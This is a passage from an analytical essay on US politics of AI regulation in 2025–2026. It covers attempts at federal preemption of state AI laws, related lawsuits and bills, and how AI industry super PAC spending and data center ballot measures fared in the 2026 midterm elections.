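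The companies were divided too. Several of the largest favored the moratorium, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called ten years without state rules too blunt. The proposal was also unusually ambitious, because it would have canceled a wide range of state laws and offered no federal protection in exchange. A narrower proposal might have kept Blackburn's support, and opponents would have had more trouble forcing the issue without her. The vote is therefore better evidence about blanket moratoriums than about preemption in general.

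### The defense bill and the executive order

By November 2025, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). This time they hoped to attach it to the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. President Trump publicly backed the idea.

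The opponents now knew what to look for and whom to call. Thirty-six attorneys general signed a new letter, and some prominent Republicans also objected. In early December congressional leaders released the text of the defense bill without the AI language. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said they would look for another place to put it. Because there was no separate vote, it is harder than in July to tell whose objections mattered. But the episode suggests that a coalition is much easier to assemble the second time, which weakens the advantage an industry usually gains by waiting for attention to fade.

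Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main measures. The first creates a Justice Department AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The second denies states with "onerous" AI laws federal broadband money that isn't needed for building networks.

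A president can issue an executive order without Congress, which makes it faster than a statute but also weaker. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. That is difficult when Congress has passed no general AI law.

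The funding condition could be more effective, because a state can lose money even if its law stands. A legislature expecting $300 million for broadband might hesitate over an AI law that it valued at less. But the Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending, so a state that lost money could argue in court that the president had no right to add the condition.

States kept legislating despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that states were regulating AI more six months after the order than before it. Legislators had moved to narrower bills on subjects such as children's chatbots and AI in employment. The order may have contributed to that shift, but Levy links it to governors vetoing or derailing earlier broad bills they considered too hard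 on the industry.

### State laws in court

The administration's legal theory depends on implied preemption, in which a court finds that a state law conflicts with federal law even though Congress never expressly overrode it. Trump's order suggested that a state that makes developers alter a model's truthful answers to prevent discrimination may be requiring them to deceive consumers, which federal law prohibits. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that makes a similar argument. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft treated a law like Colorado's AI act as preempted to the extent it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

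EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law. Even if the commission adopts the statement, judges don't have to accept its view. The act was also an odd example, because Colorado had already repealed it by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The Justice Department had joined xAI in suing over the act, but the legislature replaced it before any judge decided whether it was lawful. That removed the duty to prevent discrimination without the plaintiffs having to prove their case, but it gave them no precedent to use against other states.

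xAI has done worse elsewhere. In July 2026 it sued to stop Minnesota from enforcing a ban on "nudification" technology, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the company based its case on freedom of speech and asked for emergency relief three days before the law took effect. The judge refused, and on September 4 he also denied a longer-lasting injunction. His main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He found that the balance of interests favored the state heavily, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The company has appealed. Since much of the ruling turned on delay, a company that sued promptly over a different law might fare better.

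In California, a district court refused to block the law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, and xAI appealed that decision too. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's argument that transparency serves an important governmental interest.

Litigation suits a concentrated interest because one company can sue without persuading voters, legislators or even its competitors. Olson's theory also explains why xAI might end up suing alone. A favorable precedent would help every other AI company even if they didn't join the suit, so they can save their legal fees and avoid being seen to defend nudification.

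### The case for one national rule

The industry usually argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow American development and give China an advantage (summarized in Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). AI companies and investors have spent heavily on super PACs that promote this view. Parts of the argument are strong, so the spending is not a reason to dismiss it.

Some differences between state laws are only inconvenient. A developer can meet both California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and New York's 72-hour one by reporting within 72 hours, with some extra paperwork. The laws would conflict if one state required hiring software to correct for racial disparities and another forbade it to take race into account, because a company would then need two products. Such conflicts justify a national rule on the disputed subject, but they are a poor reason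 to cancel laws that don't conflict.

The interstate commerce argument is more fundamental. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rule may determine how the model works for people in every other state. Suppose a rule would cost AI companies $200 million and bring the whole country $150 million in benefits. It should not pass. But a state with 10 percent of the country's people and only 2 percent of the companies' owners and employees could still gain from passing it, because its residents would receive about $15 million of the benefits and bear about $4 million of the costs.

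| | Whole country | That state |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $150 million | $15 million |
| Costs | $200 million | $4 million |
| Net result | −$50 million | +$11 million |

The state's legislators would be right to vote for the rule if they cared only about their own residents, because nearly all the cost would fall on people elsewhere, who can't vote them out. California is a less clear example, because many AI companies are based there and it would bear much of the cost itself. That could lead it to regulate too little. Parinandi likewise sees a need for federal action where states compete for AI investment and let the harm spread across their borders.

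Courts will not necessarily strike down state AI laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law on how farmers must house pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. A state law can therefore change how an industry works nationally and still be constitutional, which is one reason AI companies need Congress to block state laws.

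All these arguments favor a national standard, which a moratorium does not provide. If state rules are badly designed because each legislature considers only its own residents' interests, the remedy is a legislature that considers everyone's. A federal law also has risks. If Congress chooses the wrong rule and forbids alternatives, no state can show that a better one works. Congress seldom revisits its laws quickly, while California passed two frontier AI bills in two years. A single set of rules would also let the industry focus its lobbying for weaker rules in one place.

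### Federal bills in 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The bipartisan proposals went further and offered federal duties in exchange for limits on the states. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined a three-year preemption clause with requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. In a statement quoted in Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, Trahan said she wanted to address AI's threats "without smothering American innovation".

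A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away existing protections. But the same article reported that the draft would not override laws such as the one Illinois had just passed. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft.

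Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in committee. The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but praised the new bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions, in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

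Trahan went further on November 19, after the elections, and called for "floor preemption". A federal floor replaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place, while a ceiling overrides the stronger ones too. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply under a floor but not under a ceiling.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties offered in return | Result |
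|---|---|---|---|
| **House budget bill, May 2025** | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate struck it |
| **Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025** | Fewer laws, for five years | None | Collapsed in a day |
| **Great American AI Act, June 2026** | Some AI laws, for three years | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection, verification | Sponsors revised it |
| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026** | New duties for developers in three areas | Transparency, audits, incident reports | In committee |
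| **Trahan's plan, November 2026** | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Similar to the FRONTIER Act | Bill being rewritten |

Each proposal would have taken less power from the states than the one before, as one would expect when supporters of a new law have to make concessions to organized opponents. A federal floor might satisfy the states, but it would give companies little of what they want, since any state could still exceed it. It would also lead to litigation over which law is stronger. For instance, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only after a death, while the federal law allowed 15 days but also covered near misses.

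### Prospects from January 2027

The current Congress has little time left to pass a bill before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, when unpassed bills expire and their sponsors must start again. Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

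Democrats will then control both chambers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations Democrats have promised, including one of the chipmaker Nvidia. Subpoenas and televised hearings could produce the kind of scandal that Culpepper considers important. AI has also become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates asking for a plan to regulate AI from the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, answered with proposals for mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Hickenlooper's letter did not mention preemption, the question most likely to divide supporters of a federal law.

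The administration still wants a light national standard, but it has started to supervise AI more closely. Mitchell reported in June that Trump had signed an order asking some companies to let the government review frontier models for 30 days before release. In November the Justice Department formed a task force to coordinate its cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Neither step requires the administration to tolerate state laws, and it can keep suing states whatever Congress does.

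Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so under current rules they would need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Trump could then veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A federal ceiling on state rules would probably fail in the House if it lacked strong federal duties, and a federal floor with strong duties could fail in the Senate or at the White House. If nothing passes, the state laws stay in force. Companies usually benefit from the many points at which a bill can fail, but here they need one to pass. Their best chance may come from new state laws, each of which gives them a reason to accept stricter federal duties in exchange for uniform rules.

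## What did the 2026 US elections show about industry money and voters?

AI companies and investors spent heavily in 2026 to shape the Congress that will decide whether federal law should override state AI laws. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. They lost several of the races on which they spent the most. But the results are an imperfect test of whether voters can beat an industry, because AI money backed both sides of the argument about regulation and Democrats did well almost everywhere.

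### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The few people with the most at stake gave most of the money, as Olson would have expected.

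Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic is a major backer, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a nonprofit that can pay its staff with Anthropic's money has less need to compete with the super PACs for other donors.

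Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, since a federal AI law would probably need votes from both parties.

Companies and their trade groups far outnumber everyone else in lobbying, but the election money was much more even. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by late June, groups that favored lighter rules had spent $22 million and groups that favored stronger ones nearly $28 million. Supporters of regulation kept up largely because people and companies with a financial interest in AI also funded their side.

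### Fairshake's method

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter in California and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in New York. All three lost (Piper 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). Fortune (2024) noted that the crypto groups' advertisements in crucial races avoided mentioning crypto. The groups needed other politicians to notice what happened to crypto's critics, which didn't require changing anyone's opinion of crypto.

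Suppose that sponsoring a strict AI bill would raise a legislator's chance of reelection by 1 percentage point, because voters mildly approve. A super PAC attacks one sponsor in ten, and an attack lowers the target's chance by 30 points. Sponsoring the bill then carries an expected loss of

0.1 × 30 = 3 points

which outweighs the gain. Most legislators decline, and the super PAC pays nothing for the bills that they never introduce. But if an attack also brings the target publicity and donations, so that it costs only 5 points, the expected loss is half a point and sponsoring the bill is worthwhile again.

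Piper argued that the method works for crypto because few voters follow the subject, but fails for AI because Americans are beginning to care about it intensely. A candidate who is attacked can then campaign against the attacker. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that both AI networks were also trying to influence other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that regulating AI without the industry's input would bring attacks, and Public First that it would bring help.

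### New York's 12th District

The main test of the method came on June 23, in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's top target. He warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Public First and its allies then spent even more to help Bores.

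Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed, finished a close second to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, who won the nomination with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher also wanted to regulate AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

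It is unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly won him the seat. But Calvin had campaigned for the same kind of law as Bores, and candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn their names, especially with many millions of dollars in friendly advertising. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. In a news story that Encode AI reposted, a person familiar with the network's strategy said it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else.

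Published figures for spending on the race differ widely, mainly because they count different groups.

| Published in 2026 | For Bores | Against Bores | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 17 | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged | $7.6 million | AI groups and one donor, a week before the vote |
| June 26 | $19 million | $8 million | All AI safety super PACs; Leading the Future |
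| October 29 | $21.3 million for and against together | | The two main networks |
| November 4 | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | The two main networks |

Rogelberg's total for all safety groups, $19 million, is $4 million more than Public First's $15 million. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged $3.5 million to help Bores, which would account for most of the difference. Sataua puts all outside money in the race at more than $40 million. Rogelberg's $27 million plus Bloomberg's $10 million comes to $37 million, so other groups probably spent the rest. Sledge and Sataua still differ by nearly $2 million in their totals for the two networks, perhaps because they assigned some smaller committees differently.

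Bores lost even though his allies spent about twice as much as the industry-backed Leading the Future. This is evidence against the idea that money decides such races.

### The general election

After New York, the networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in the bank. It ended up spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

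Direct spending may not account for all the industry money in the elections. Sledge's investigation also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, according to White's totals. The Democratic total is higher because about $27 million went to the fight over Bores, in which every serious candidate was a Democrat. Without that race, the totals would be roughly $23 million for Democrats and $29 million for Republicans, so the difference doesn't mean the industry preferred Democrats.

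The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina. Two super PACs, one of them Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham. Other counts put the AI money at $4.1 million or $4.5 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in ads and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent. The industry's support gave Andrews something to attack. Fairshake had largely avoided this problem in 2024 by keeping cryptocurrency out of its ads.

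The table adds other competitive races from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a smaller, conservative AI group. Some of the money went to a candidate's primary campaign, where it may have achieved its immediate purpose.

| Race | AI group | Party it helped | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an ally | Republican | $4.8 million | Lost |
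| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Republican | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | Republican, in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Democratic | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Republican | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Republican, in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
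| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Republican, in the primary | About $270,000 | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Democratic | $600,000 | Won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Republican | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Republican | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Republican | $171,000 | Lost |
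| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Republican | $81,000 | Lost |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races here, and Public First's side won two of its four. The candidates' party explains the results much better than which network backed them. Only one of the ten efforts to elect Republicans succeeded, while both efforts to elect Democrats did. In Florida's 25th District, the network that wanted stronger AI rules backed the losing Republican, and the network that wanted lighter rules backed the winning Democrat. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans it backed also lost.

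### Win rates and safe seats

Super PACs can still report high win rates because they choose which races to enter. A Fairshake spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56 percent. White's figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, so the two must have counted a few races differently, but the gap between the two groups is too large for that to matter.

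Fairshake did even worse when measured by dollars instead of races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The largest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him. Fairshake won one of four competitive general-election races.

White found that crypto and AI super PACs, taken together, also preferred safe seats. Of the 171 contests they entered, including primaries, 105 (61 percent) were safe bets, but these received only 18 percent of the money. Competitive contests received 72 percent, far more than the 5 percent Sledge reported, because White's figure includes crypto spending and primaries such as Bores's.

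Spending $150,000 on a safe seat won't change the result, but it can make sense for an industry because it may earn the gratitude of someone who will vote on AI bills for years. Super PACs had more influence in the primaries, because fewer people vote in them and every serious candidate may come from the same party. White's *Election results* reviewed 88 seats with primary spending and found that crypto and AI groups achieved their goal in 80. That figure includes favorites, so it doesn't show that the money decided all 80 nominations.

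But a high win rate among favorites does little to help an industry that is trying to frighten legislators. A member in a close race will look instead at the results in Ohio and South Carolina. In October, before those results were in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why data centers mobilized people

In the same elections, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on restricting or temporarily banning data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They sided against data centers in every vote except one in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*. No dispute over model safety has mobilized ordinary voters in this way.

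Olson's condition for joining in helps explain the difference. The risk from an AI model is spread over everyone, but a data center has an address. Suppose a proposed one would lower the value of each of 300 nearby homes by $20,000. A homeowner who values an hour at $20 has reason to spend it at a council meeting if doing so raises the chance of stopping the project by more than 1 in 1,000, since

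0.001 × $20,000 = $20

That is quite plausible with a small council and 50 people in the room. The neighbors can also see who came and who didn't. Their combined loss would be only $6 million, but each of them has far more at stake than the $10 the hypothetical safety rule was worth to a resident, so they are much more likely to act.

The neighbors who oppose a data center are also a concentrated interest, so a local contest over one is interest-group politics. In some ways they are in a stronger position than the company. They want to keep the building out of one place, while the company may be able to build elsewhere and so has less reason to keep fighting.

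Electricity bills spread the cost more widely, but people see them every month. A family whose bill rises by $15 a month, or $180 a year, may look for someone to blame. Politicians told voters whom to blame. In Ohio, Brown accused his opponent, Jon Husted, of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires to bring a huge data center to Wood County. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, said in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) that builders received tax breaks while voters faced higher utility costs and trouble getting water. Data centers may not have caused every increase, but voters could easily connect them and their tax breaks to higher bills. Cameron thought an unorganized public needed a connection like this to hold politicians to account.

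Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, Newsweek reported, nearly twice what all AI super PACs spent in the federal elections. Free riding did not deter this spending because a party keeps most of the benefit of winning seats, so it will pay to publicize a grievance that voters would not have paid to publicize themselves. Husted responded with a bill to keep households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it did not pass.

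### Polls and ballot measures

Public opinion was favorable to such a campaign. In a Gallup survey from May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites an exit poll from Time in which 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their vote for Congress.

That last figure seems to conflict with a poll earlier in the year by Blue Rose Research, which found that AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other. But the polls asked different questions, and a voter can call ten issues a major factor while ranking only one first. Blue Rose also asked about AI in general, before most of the fall advertising. The exit poll is therefore better evidence that voters had heard about data centers and cared to some degree than that 56 percent of them would have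 switched parties over the issue.

Ballot measures avoid this problem because each covers a single issue. A voter can reject a data center without giving up a preferred candidate, so even a weak opinion counts as a full vote. The results of the 41 measures overstate national opposition somewhat, because such measures were probably most common where a project had already angered people or opponents were well organized. But this can hardly explain 40 defeats on its own, and Gallup's result also points to national opposition.

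The practical effect may be smaller than the election results suggest. Mathis reports that Politico expected the elections to make data centers more expensive to build but probably not to stop them, and noted that companies could turn to states with fewer restrictions. Keeping a data center out protects a town, but it doesn't make a model trained in another state any safer. If enough places refuse data centers, the shortage of computing power could slow AI development, though probably few nearby residents had that in mind.

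### Did voters punish the AI industry?

Newsweek claimed that incumbents with the strongest records of support for AI were the most likely to lose. It had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). It rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost, or 87 percent, as boosters. In the Senate, it counted two boosters among five defeated Republican incumbents but reported this as 60 percent instead of 40. The 60 percent figure would be right only if Graham were included, but Newsweek mentioned her for the AI money behind her, not for her score. One of the two boosters, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat, not an incumbent senator. Without her, one of the four defeated senators was a booster.

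The House figure has a more serious problem, because Newsweek did not report what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If 187 of 220 House Republicans were boosters, for example, the share would be 85 percent.

| Invented example | Members | Lost | Share who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 187 | 13 | 7.0% |
| Other Republicans | 33 | 2 | 6.1% |

In that case, boosters would make up 87 percent of the losers but would have been hardly more likely to lose than other House Republicans. If only half of House Republicans were boosters, finding 13 boosters among the 15 losers would be strong evidence for Newsweek's claim.

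Support for data centers also follows party. On Newsweek's scale, congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, while the parties were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Any election that went badly for Republicans would therefore have removed many supporters of data centers, whatever voters thought of AI. In 2026, Democrats gained seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). One of the seven was in Kansas, where Democrats had not won a Senate race since 1932 and where White found only $81,000 in AI money behind the Republican. If Democrats could win there, Graham might have lost in South Carolina even if the AI industry had stayed out of the race.

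The industry's interpretation is similar. Kovacevich said the results offered little evidence of a mandate to crack down on AI or data centers, and warned against confusing "an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate". He added that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed banning data centers had won at a higher rate than those who supported a ban. That comparison is limited because the two groups ran in different states, and the candidates who opposed a ban may have had easier races. A politician can also oppose a ban and still want strict limits. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to restrict data center development.

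Kovacevich is probably right about Congress, but his argument doesn't explain the ballot measures. Trump was not on those ballots, and restrictions passed almost everywhere that people voted on them. The results fit a narrower conclusion, that voters rejected data centers when asked directly, but pro-AI candidates lost more because of their party than because of their stance on AI. Two Republican contests in Utah in June, which a Democratic wave could not affect, had mixed results. Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, but Representative Blake Moore defeated a challenger who had made his position on a large data center project a central issue.

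Politicians will act on what they believe voters meant, and some have already changed their positions. On November 11, a week after the results, Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centers.
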